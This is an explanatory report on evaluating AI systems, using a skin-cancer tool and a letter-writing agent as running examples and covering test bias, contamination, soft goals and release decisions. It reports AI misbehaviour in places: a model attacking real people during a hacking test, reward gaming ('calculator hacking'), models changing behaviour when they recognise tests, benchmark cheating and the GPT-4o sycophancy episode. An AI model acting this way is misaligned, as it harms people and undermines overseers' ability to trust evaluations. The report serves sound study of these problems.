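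Developers scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluators 2.64. These averages probably overstate the difference, because the researchers searched for outside papers on each topic and kept mainly peer-reviewed ones, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for any topic it left out. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent coverage, but only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. One interviewee thought sensitive content got more attention because people know more about how to measure it.

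Tests also represent some people better than others. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 sets of test questions that found several had too many questions about men and Western places. In housing, NFHA reports that existing benchmarks largely fail to measure whether AI steers people towards particular neighbourhoods, so a model could score well on them and still discriminate.

Language can create a similar gap. If the practices test their letter-writing agent without any Urdu letters, they will not find out that its Urdu letters are poor, even by scoring each language separately.

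Independent testers can help because they suspect different problems than the developers do. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders often provided the most thorough analyses of bias and of performance differences between groups. But outsiders mostly examined well-known models, especially American ones, and they could not reliably assess energy use or working conditions without information from the developers. The maker of a little-known tool for analyzing skin photographs cannot count on volunteers, so it may have to pay dermatologists at another hospital to choose their own photographs and look for failures.

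### Finding harms that have no test

Examining ordinary use without deciding in advance what to look for can also reveal untested harms. This might have helped OpenAI in 2025, when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update after releasing it without a specific test for excessive flattery.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have since tried a method of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. An automated system then searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted the known kinds.

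The researchers compared this method with an existing test made up of prompts on which earlier models had failed. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while the selected prompts did so in 7. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but this is unusually direct evidence that choosing test prompts by past failures can give misleading results.

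The random sample was less good at predicting exact rates. Overall, it did no better than assuming each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Its forecast for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1, was 21 times too low. The researchers say, however, that searching the replies in this way would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release.

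Random samples are also poor at finding rare harms. If a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains no example of some harm, its true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. The skin tool missed 5 melanomas among the 7,925 patients it marked "do not refer". A dermatologist who reviewed 100 of those results at random would probably see none of the 5, but might notice more common oddities, such as pen marks on the skin affecting the result. The team still needs its archive of known melanomas to measure how many the tool misses.

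Because outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues found the predictions weaker but still informative. Older public conversations may not reflect how people use AI now. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

Incident reports are another source of tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,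 that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so a test based on one incident revealed a wider problem.

The practices could do the same on a smaller scale. If a tattoo turns out to have hidden a patient's melanoma, the developers should add that photograph to the fixed tests and collect more like it, because one case isn't enough to estimate how often the tool fails. They should also record whether a relevant test existed when each incident happened. In the model above, 25 of the 40 harms that the automated tests miss have no test. A similar share in the incident log would suggest that the team needs new tests more than better versions of its current ones.

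This log has its own selection bias, because it contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A patient who moves away before the diagnosis may never appear in it. The practices can reduce this bias by searching cancer registers for all their patients.

### Which results get published

Automated tests can produce a complete record, but people decide how much of it to report. They can bias the report by choosing a favourable metric or version after seeing the results, or by leaving out whole topics.

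Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental impact had fallen sharply, from an average score of 2.25 for the four models in their sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias declined less steadily and recovered somewhat in the last quarter they studied. One interviewee attributed the lack of environmental reporting to the fact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they help the business or "if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, and the scores measure how much detail developers published, not how well they tested.

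Drug trials show how much a summary can leave out. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) compared public sources, such as journal articles, with drug companies' full reports on eight trials. No public source listed every adverse event (any medical problem during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it), but the full reports appeared to do so.

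In one trial of quetiapine for bipolar depression, participants had 316 different types of adverse event. Every public source on that trial that stated a selection rule reported only events that affected at least 10% of patients on the drug and were at least twice as common as with a placebo. Of the 316 types, 5 met this rule. A rule that included any event affecting at least 1% of patients in any group would have covered 126. The researchers found no evidence that any of the trials they examined had set such a rule in advance.

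A frequency rule is especially risky for rare but serious harms. The skin tool misses 5 melanomas among 10,000 patients, or 0.05%, so a report that covered only errors affecting at least 1% of patients would omit them. The maker should publish the result of every planned test, including failures and tests that did not work. If it also publishes a summary, it should set the selection rule beforehand and link to the full results.

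Mayo-Wilson and colleagues warn that fixing the rule is not enough, because combining several selectively reported trials still gives a biased answer. Cresswell wants AI researchers to agree on standards for reporting effects on several aspects, so that nobody can quietly leave out a bad result. Reuel and colleagues add that legal protection for honest reporting could make companies less afraid to disclose problems. Both ideas seem sensible, but neither paper tests them.

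### Test data seen in training

Repeating a test does not correct an inflated score if the system was trained on some of the test cases. Suppose the skin tool finds 90% of new melanomas but all of those in its training data. If half of the test melanomas were also in the training data, it would score 95% every time.

Branford and Kraft describe a case in which outsiders could not easily rule this out. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which used its results on the problems to advertise its o3 model. The two companies had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and had agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but it is a reason to check who pays for an independent test and who can see the questions.

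The usual remedy is *blind test data*, which developers cannot see. The NIST programme mentioned earlier, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), uses such data and was launched in July 2026. According to PYMNTS, it will start with models that handle both images and text, and with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Developers can submit models, and researchers can contribute datasets on which NIST will test leading models. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, beginning with a limited number of outside models and tasks.

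It is too early to measure AITE's effect. NIST warns that the first results will cover few tasks and may not predict a model's performance in ordinary use. Participation is also voluntary, so developers who expect a poor score may not take part. Hidden data does not stop developers from tailoring a model to a familiar style of test. Branford and Kraft mention suspicions that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench, a programming test.

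The skin tool needs its own blind data, because AITE's first subjects do not include skin cancer. The auditor already keeps the final test photographs, and should also check that none of those patients appear in the training data, since the tool could have learned the answer from another photograph of the same melanoma. Photographs taken after training ended are safer still. If recall is much lower on them than on older photographs, some of the older ones may have been in the training data, although the new cases could also be harder.

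### Models that recognise a test

An automated test can also mislead even when it runs as planned, because a language model that detects the test may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they change their behaviour as a result.

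Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found that telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark reduced its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the same message had little effect on Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*) found that six models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

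Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

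More realistic tests can help. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. This problem mainly concerns the letter-writing agent, since the skin tool only classifies photographs. With suitable privacy safeguards, the practices could have a new version of the agent redraft last month's letters without sending them. It would need a realistic copy of the patient records, which is harder to build than a set of conversations. After release, doctors could grade a random sample of real letters by the same rules. If the share of unacceptable letters differs from the test result by more than chance would explain, the practices should rely on the real letters and revise the test.

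## Working with goals and constraints that stay soft

The plan for the skin tool leaves two goals to a panel of doctors and patients: the doctor stays in control, and patients can question a referral. Cresswell gives no method for handling such goals, but other fields have at least five, and many goals will need more than one. It makes sense to try them roughly in the order below, because the first two take little effort and give the team something a server can check, while the others take more of people's time.

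### A proxy with its gaps written down

Suppose the practices repeat the earlier phone survey with 100 referred patients each quarter, as a proxy for being able to question a referral. The survey does not measure fear, but the practices can still use it if they record its limits next to it:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Share of 100 referred patients, phoned within a week, who can explain the referral and how to ask for a second opinion |
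| What it leaves out | Fear of the doctor, patients who do not answer the phone, and patients who need an interpreter |
| Sign that it has come apart from the goal | The phone score rises by at least 10 points, but no more patients say in interviews that they feel free to ask |
| What happens then | The panel stops using the score and reads the interviews |

*Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the actions NIST suggests for measuring AI risks. One is to document the assumptions behind a measurement, to "ensure proxies accurately reflect the concept being measured". Documentation cannot ensure that, but it shows the team what to check. The US health programmes that used cost as a proxy for need could have noted that cost leaves out people who need care but cannot get it. That note would have pointed them to the comparison Obermeyer and colleagues later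 made.

The check has to use different evidence from the proxy. Suppose receptionists start reminding departing patients how to get a second opinion. The phone score rises from 72 to 90, but in quarterly interviews with 30 patients, the number who feel free to question the doctor rises only from 15 to 16. With 30 interviews, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the practices cannot rule out an improvement, but they have no good reason to report the 90 as progress.

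Proxies most often fail because people forget the gaps, for example when someone copies the 90 into an annual report without the rest of the table. The practices can make this less likely by always printing the main gap beside the number, as in "90 of 100 can explain the referral (does not cover fear of asking)".

### A rule or design feature

A team can sometimes turn part of a vague goal into a feature that anyone can check. For example, the practices could promise that a second doctor will review the tool's result and reply within five working days if a patient asks. The promise should cover "do not refer" results as well as referrals, because all 5 missed melanomas were among the 7,925 patients the tool did not refer.

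A server can check that every letter mentions the review and that every request got a reply in time. The review process also produces evidence, and Winters and Fergusson list such recourse mechanisms among NIST's suggestions for tracking risks that current methods may not be able to measure. Their list also includes keeping statistics on complaints, response times and how often users override the system.

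A review process can be in place without doing any good. Suppose 2% of the patients whom the tool did not refer ask for a review, which makes about 160 requests, and the second doctor never changes the result. The doctor may be approving everything without looking, but a careful doctor might also change nothing, because if the requests came at random, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of those 160 patients had a missed melanoma. To tell the difference, the practices could add archived photographs of melanomas that the tool missed to the doctor's cases and check whether the doctor finds them. The doctor should judge each photograph before seeing the tool's result.

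A low number of requests is just as hard to interpret, because patients may be content or may not have read the letter. Staff may also start to answer every objection by pointing to the review form instead of listening. It seems best to treat the rule as a minimum and keep the rest of the goal on the list of soft goals.

### Structured judgement

If proxies and rules leave too much of a goal uncovered, people have to judge whether it has been met. Carol Smith (2024) argues in *Letting Go of the Numbers* that teams need qualitative evidence even when they have good figures, because the figures rarely give them enough detail about a user's problem to fix it. For example, a log might show that one practice stopped using the skin tool in May, but not that its doctors found the camera too slow.

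Unstructured judgement depends heavily on who speaks first and which cases people happen to remember. A team can reduce both problems with this procedure:

1. Write a rubric, a short list of questions that explains what counts as a yes and gives examples.
2. Choose the cases at random.
3. Have at least three people rate every case alone before they discuss any of them.
4. Measure how far they agree.
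5. Apply a rule, fixed beforehand, about what to do when they disagree.

Suppose a patient, a nurse and a doctor from another practice watch 50 recorded consultations, with the permission of everyone in them. They judge whether the patient in each one had a real chance to question the referral. Under the rubric, the doctor must have invited questions before booking the appointment and answered them properly.

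| Ratings | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Three yes | 30 |
| Two yes, one no | 8 |
| One yes, two no | 6 |
| Three no | 6 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. All three pairs of raters agree on the 36 unanimous consultations, and one pair in three agrees on the other 14, so observed agreement is (36 + 14/3) / 50, or 81.3%. The raters answered yes 112 times out of 150 and no 38 times, so chance agreement is (112/150)² + (38/150)², or 62.2%. Kappa is then (0.813 − 0.622) / (1 − 0.622), or about 0.51, which is below the minimum of 0.70 that Caban proposes for scoring safety or fairness.

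Before changing the rubric, the panel should look at who disagreed. Suppose the patient gave the only "no" in all 8 consultations with two yeses, and that in the 6 with one yes, the yes came from the doctor four times and the nurse twice. The doctor would have seen a real chance to ask in 84% of consultations, and the patient in only 60%. Dropping the patient would raise kappa to about 0.59, making the ratings more reliable but not necessarily more valid, because the panel would lose the person most likely to know how it feels to be unable to ask.

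The right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. If the raters understood "invited questions" differently, the team should rewrite the rubric and have them rate new consultations. If only one rater noticed the doctor glancing at the clock, a discussion may settle it. But if they all noticed it and disagree about how much it matters, further discussion may simply wear down the least confident person, so the panel should report both figures, 84% and 60%. The panel should agree on these responses before the rating starts, because afterwards anybody who dislikes the result can say the rubric was unclear.

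### Criteria from the people affected

In the example, the developers wrote the rubric, so the patient could only answer the developers' questions. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, involved people earlier. To measure whether AI-generated pictures of culturally important objects were appropriate, they let members of three communities define "appropriate".

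The 27 participants were 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects, such as a guide cane or a traditional racing boat, in hour-long online workshops. Participants considered real and generated pictures, with spoken or written descriptions for those who needed them. They said whether each picture was fit to show the public and why, then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned the answers into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet every criterion to pass.

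The participants knew things that a language model did not. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics, its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display with visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person. Participants also had preferences that nobody could have looked up. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, but the blind participants wanted pictures to show a braille keyboard, partly because it fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

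A researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, and the results matched the majority view for over 80% of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had built the rubrics from those same views. Participants disagreed with one another about a third of the pictures.

The rubrics were also hard to automate. GPT-4o applied them to 300 new pictures and agreed with a researcher on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. The researcher judged none of the racing boat pictures acceptable, but GPT-4o passed 17% of them. The two agreed less than half the time on about a tenth of the 48 criteria. Many of the criteria that GPT-4o handled badly were very important to participants.

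Johnson and colleagues left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this could reinforce dominant views. Leaving out contested criteria would be a bigger problem for the skin tool. If 3 of 12 patients have dark skin, and only those 3 want doctors to say how well the tool works on dark skin, a rule that keeps only widely shared criteria would drop theirs. The practices should keep a list of contested criteria, note who wanted each one and why, and have the panel decide on each separately.

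The researchers paid each UK participant £75, so a similar workshop for 12 patients would cost £900 plus staff time. The researchers call their approach consultation because participants had no control over the final rubrics. The practices could go further by asking patients to approve the final wording. They should also interview some patients privately, because people who are afraid to question a doctor are unlikely to volunteer for a workshop about it.

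### A written argument from mixed evidence

Some goals need several kinds of evidence that do not fit into one rubric. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Its writers state a main claim, break it into smaller claims, link each one to evidence and list the remaining doubts. British regulators have required safety cases from the nuclear and offshore oil industries for decades.

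The same format can be used for goals other than safety. For the claim that the doctor stays in real control of the skin tool, it might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors form their own view first | The software shows its result only after the doctor has entered an opinion | Some doctors may enter anything to see the result sooner |
| Doctors notice wrong results | In a test, they caught 31 of 40 deliberately wrong results | They may check less carefully on a busy day |
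| Doctors feel free to overrule the tool | 12 doctors said so in interviews, and no target rewards agreement with the tool | Doctors may not admit to feeling pressure |
| Doctors keep their skill at recognising melanoma | None yet; a yearly test without the tool starts this autumn | A decline may take years to appear |

The last row is a good reason to use this method. A list of test scores would have left out doctors' skills, but here a reader can see that evidence about them is missing and ask whether the main claim holds without it.

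People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The practices could guard against this bias by asking a doctor who does not use the tool to write the strongest case against the main claim.

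### Comparing designs with a softgoal graph

A safety case usually concerns one design, but a team can compare several designs before building any of them by drawing a *softgoal graph*. The method comes from requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a system has to do. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of a 2000 textbook by Lawrence Chung, Brian Nixon, Eric Yu and John Mylopoulos, explains it using a credit card system. The main goals go at the top of the graph, smaller goals below them and design options at the bottom. Links show how each option affects the goals. For example, checking whether users are entitled to see an account makes accounts more confidential and more accurate but slows the system down.

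Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, define four types of link by the strength of the evidence they represent:

- *Make*: the option is sufficient evidence that the system meets the goal.
- *Help*: the option is weak evidence that it does.
- *Hurt*: the option is weak evidence that it does not.
- *Break*: the option is sufficient evidence that it does not.

Horkoff and Yu (2009), in *A Qualitative, Interactive Evaluation Procedure for Goal- and Agent-Oriented Models*, set out how labels pass up the graph. "Satisfied" means there is enough evidence that the system meets the goal, and "denied" means there is enough evidence that it does not. In a simplified form, the steps are:

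1. Choose a design and label its features "satisfied".
2. Follow the links upwards. From a satisfied feature, a make link gives the goal the label "satisfied", a help link "partly satisfied", a hurt link "partly denied" and a break link "denied".
3. If several labels reach the same goal, check whether they all point the same way and at least one is a full label. If so, the goal takes the full label. Otherwise, people who know the subject decide.
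4. If a goal needs all of its parts, give it the worst label among them.
5. Decide whether the label at the top is good enough.

Suppose the practices are choosing between two designs for the goal "patients can understand and question a referral". In the "book first" design, the software books the specialist appointment as soon as the doctor confirms the referral, and the patient learns the details from a letter. In the "talk first" design, the patient gets the same letter, but before booking anything, the doctor explains the referral, asks the patient to repeat the reason in their own words, and invites questions.

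| Feature | Design | Link to "understand" | Link to "question" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter that explains the referral and how to get a review | Both | Help | Help |
| Booking before the patient has agreed | Book first | None | Break |
| Patient repeats the reason in their own words | Talk first | Make | None |
| Doctor invites questions before booking | Talk first | None | Help |

With "book first", only the letter affects understanding, so that part is partly satisfied. The "question" part gets conflicting labels, "denied" from the booking and "partly satisfied" from the letter, so the panel has to decide. It might choose "partly denied", because patients can still cancel but many will feel it is too late to object. The whole goal needs both parts, so it takes the worse label, "partly denied".

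With "talk first", understanding gets one full and one partial label in the same direction, which makes it satisfied. "Question" gets two partial labels, and the rules do not specify whether two partial labels add up to a full one. The panel chooses "partly satisfied" because some patients have said they would never question a doctor. The whole goal is then partly satisfied, so "talk first" is the better design.

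The break link is the most debatable. If the panel thought that early booking only hurts, "question" would have one weak reason for it and one weak reason against it under "book first". The panel would probably call that a conflict, which still ranks below partly satisfied.

The table leaves out the extra time doctors need for "Talk first". If the conversation adds four minutes for each of the 2,075 referred patients, the doctors will need about 138 more hours. The full graph should include a hurt link from the conversation to the goal "doctors have enough time". The graph cannot show whether 138 hours is too much, so the practices have to decide that using their ranking of the goals, and should write down why. Chung and his co-authors attach such reasons to the graph as "claims", which here might be "we can spare four minutes for one patient in five". If the practices later lose two doctors,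 they can see which decisions relied on that claim.

Programs such as RE-Tools can work out some labels automatically. Horkoff and Yu prefer to have people judge conflicting or partial evidence, and they warn that users may trust a calculated score too much when its inputs are only guesses.

The evidence for the method is thin. Horkoff and Yu describe a case study of a large social service organisation, where the analysis suggested that a discussion forum would serve its goals better than a wiki. In another, the labels on a seemingly complete graph implied that nobody would buy the technology it described, so the researchers added a factor they had missed, product lock-in. These cases show that drawing a graph can raise useful questions, but not that it leads to better systems, because nobody compared the results with those of a team that had talked the problem through without a graph.

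### Soft constraints

A soft constraint is not traded off against goals, even though people have to judge whether the system respects it. If the practices treated "the doctor must keep real control" as one goal among many, they could lose that control gradually. Each new version might find a few more melanomas but give doctors slightly less reason to check for themselves, and each trade might seem worthwhile at the time.

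It helps to split the constraint into parts and decide for each one whether anybody may trade it, and who.

| Part of the constraint | May anyone trade it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor makes every referral decision | No | Nobody; without this, it is a different product and needs a new plan |
| The doctor gives an opinion before seeing the result | Only with evidence that doctors still catch wrong results | The panel of doctors and patients |
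| The doctor has enough time with each patient | Yes, down to a minimum set by the panel | The practice managers |

The people who would gain from loosening a constraint should not be the only ones who decide on it. Managers save money if appointments are shorter, so the panel sets the minimum length. But the panel cannot waive a patient's legal rights.

Constraints also need a different burden of proof. A team can reasonably go ahead with modest evidence that it has met a soft goal, but serious doubt about whether it has met a constraint should count against the system. Suppose a new version of the skin tool finds 2 more melanomas in every 100, but doctors using it catch only 22 of 40 deliberately wrong results, down from 31. Chance would rarely produce a drop this large. The extra melanomas found do not make up for it, so the developers should find out why doctors are checking less, perhaps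 by changing how the screen presents the result, and then repeat the test.

This means the tool will keep missing those 2 melanomas in the meantime. If the panel cannot accept that, it can relax the constraint openly and record its reasons. That is better than keeping the old wording and pretending that 22 out of 40 meets it.

### Recording what nobody measures

Under Measure 1.1 of NIST's risk framework, organisations should document the risks and characteristics of trustworthiness that "will not – or cannot – be measured". These two cases are worth separating because a team that will not measure something usually lacks the time, money or wish to do so, which a manager could change. When something cannot be measured, no valid method exists yet, so its entry should include the scales that the team rejected while sorting its goals.

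NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes version 1.0 as under revision. Measure 1.1 mentions none of the topics that the White House ordered NIST to remove, so that order gives NIST no reason to delete the measure, although its number or wording could change. NIST plans to update the Playbook, its companion guide of suggested actions, after the framework. For now, a team should record that it is following version 1.0.

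An entry for the skin tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry, 4 May |
|---|---|
| Goal | Patients can question a referral |
| Status | Cannot measure at present |
| Reason | Silence may mean agreement or fear. The team considered counting patients' questions, but a patient who understands everything may ask none |
| Substitute evidence | 100 phone calls and 30 interviews each quarter; ratings of 50 consultations; requests for a review |
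| Known gap | Patients who need an interpreter |
| Owner | Dr Hughes, lead family doctor |
| Action needed if | The patient on the panel sees a real chance to ask in fewer than half of the consultations, or two patients in a quarter complain that a doctor refused to discuss a referral |
| Review date | 1 September, or earlier if the booking process changes |

The owner should be a named person with the power to delay a release or pay for more interviews. Winters and Fergusson's list also includes recording how often hard-to-measure risks occur, and how severe they are, when deciding whether to go ahead with a new version. The people making that decision should therefore receive the entry with the test results.

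### Keeping the record from becoming paperwork

Marks, the compliance consultant who reviewed NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, warned in Corporate Compliance Insights that organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The Nimrod's safety case is an example of a completed assessment with this problem. Winters and Fergusson's list illustrates how this can happen, because it has more than 100 suggested actions for measurement alone, and a small practice that wrote a document for each would have little time left to talk to patients.

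There seems to be little evidence on whether entries like the one above improve AI systems. The best reason to write them is that an unmeasured goal is otherwise missing from the report. A report with ten good figures looks complete, and a reader may not notice that none of them measures whether patients can question a referral.

The practices should write entries only for goals that the group ranked highly, and keep each to one page. The server that runs the automated tests can block a release if an entry's review is overdue, but this does not check the quality of the review. To check that, the auditor could pick one entry at random each quarter, phone its owner, and ask what evidence has arrived since the last review and what the practices did about it. If a year passes in which no entry has changed a decision, delayed a release or led anyone to collect new evidence, the practices should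 assume that the record has become paperwork and find out whether the entries, the owners or the reviews are at fault.

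## Deciding on release when metrics and judgement disagree

Evidence about a soft goal is useful only if it can stop a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had good test results for a new version of ChatGPT and a vague warning from some of its expert testers. The company trusted the test results, released the version, and had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

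Before releasing an update, OpenAI used four kinds of check:

- *Offline evaluations* ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality.
- *Expert testing*, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced people talk to the model and judge how it felt to use.
- *Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- *A/B tests* gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, preferences and usage.

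The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. None of the release tests measured it either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

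OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions did not justify holding back an update with good metrics, and completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

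The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had added to the training. If people tend to click thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training on those clicks makes the model more agreeable, and the A/B test then shows that people like it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account adds that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

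OpenAI concluded that the release had been the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it had to rely on proxies or qualitative signals and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right for this update. But people are discussing the case because it ended badly, and OpenAI's account has no figures on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

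### Later tests for sycophancy

By August 2025 OpenAI had a score for sycophancy, where lower is better. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 on conversations resembling real use, while two GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The system card does not specify whether the same scorer produced the test results. If the same scorer was used for both, training could have improved the model's score more than it reduced its sycophancy, so human ratings would be a useful extra check.

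The company later made GPT-5 warmer and friendlier. According to its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Checking this was sensible because, according to an April 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Whether a model looks sycophantic depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used SycophancyEval, which checks whether a model mirrors the user's opinion, retracts a correct answer under pressure or accepts a false premise. Recent models scored at or near 0% in almost every condition. But on ten prompts from a second test, ELEPHANT, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing of a personal dispute half the time, even though the user was in the wrong. When models were given each side of a dispute separately, they told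 both people that they were not at fault in 60% to 80% of cases, even with a method meant to improve their ethical reasoning. These samples are small, but they show why a team should not drop a concern because one old test no longer detects it. *SPINE* (2026) tests another situation, in which the user keeps up the pressure over several turns.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) counted the arguments a chatbot gave to people facing 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money. It gave 63% more arguments for the option the user already favoured than against it. On average, 102 other models from 17 companies were similarly sycophantic, and there was no upward trend over time.

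OpenAI has turned other concerns into tests. In May 2025 it said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By October it had created a set of test conversations on the subject, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also tried out its method of replaying real conversations, which its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports.

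Metrics can also disagree with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, includes results from long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's safety policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users, released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

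This decision is easier to defend than the April 2025 one, because the trial tested for the harm in question. The new model also did better on this test than the May 2026 version, whose figure was 14.8%. But a trial has to be very large to detect a rare harm, and the report does not give the size of this trial.

### Why unmeasured goals suffer

The thumbs-up signal is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

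*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. First, choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Second, a link between the measure and the goal may hold for ordinary values but fail for extreme ones. Third, people may raise the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Fourth, someone may deliberately game the measure. The second and third seem closest to the GPT-4o case. Among ordinary answers, those that please users are often helpful, but a model can also please users by agreeing with everything.

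Economists have studied a similar problem in setting pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their examples include paying teachers by their students' test scores, when schools also want teachers to encourage curiosity.

In the simplest case, the two tasks compete for the same hours, and the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and to divide them however the school asks. The school wants 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on curiosity. If the value of the teaching is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, this split gives √(20 × 20) = 20.

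The school then introduces a bonus for test scores. The teacher now works 50 hours but spends all of them on tested skills, since time spent on curiosity earns nothing. The value falls to √(50 × 0) = 0. The school was better off with the fixed salary, even though the bonus produced more work and higher scores. The result is this extreme because the example assumes that teaching is worthless if no time goes to curiosity.

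If the tasks compete less directly, a small bonus may be best. For a worker who does not mind risk, the formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper reduces to:

best bonus = B1 − k × B2

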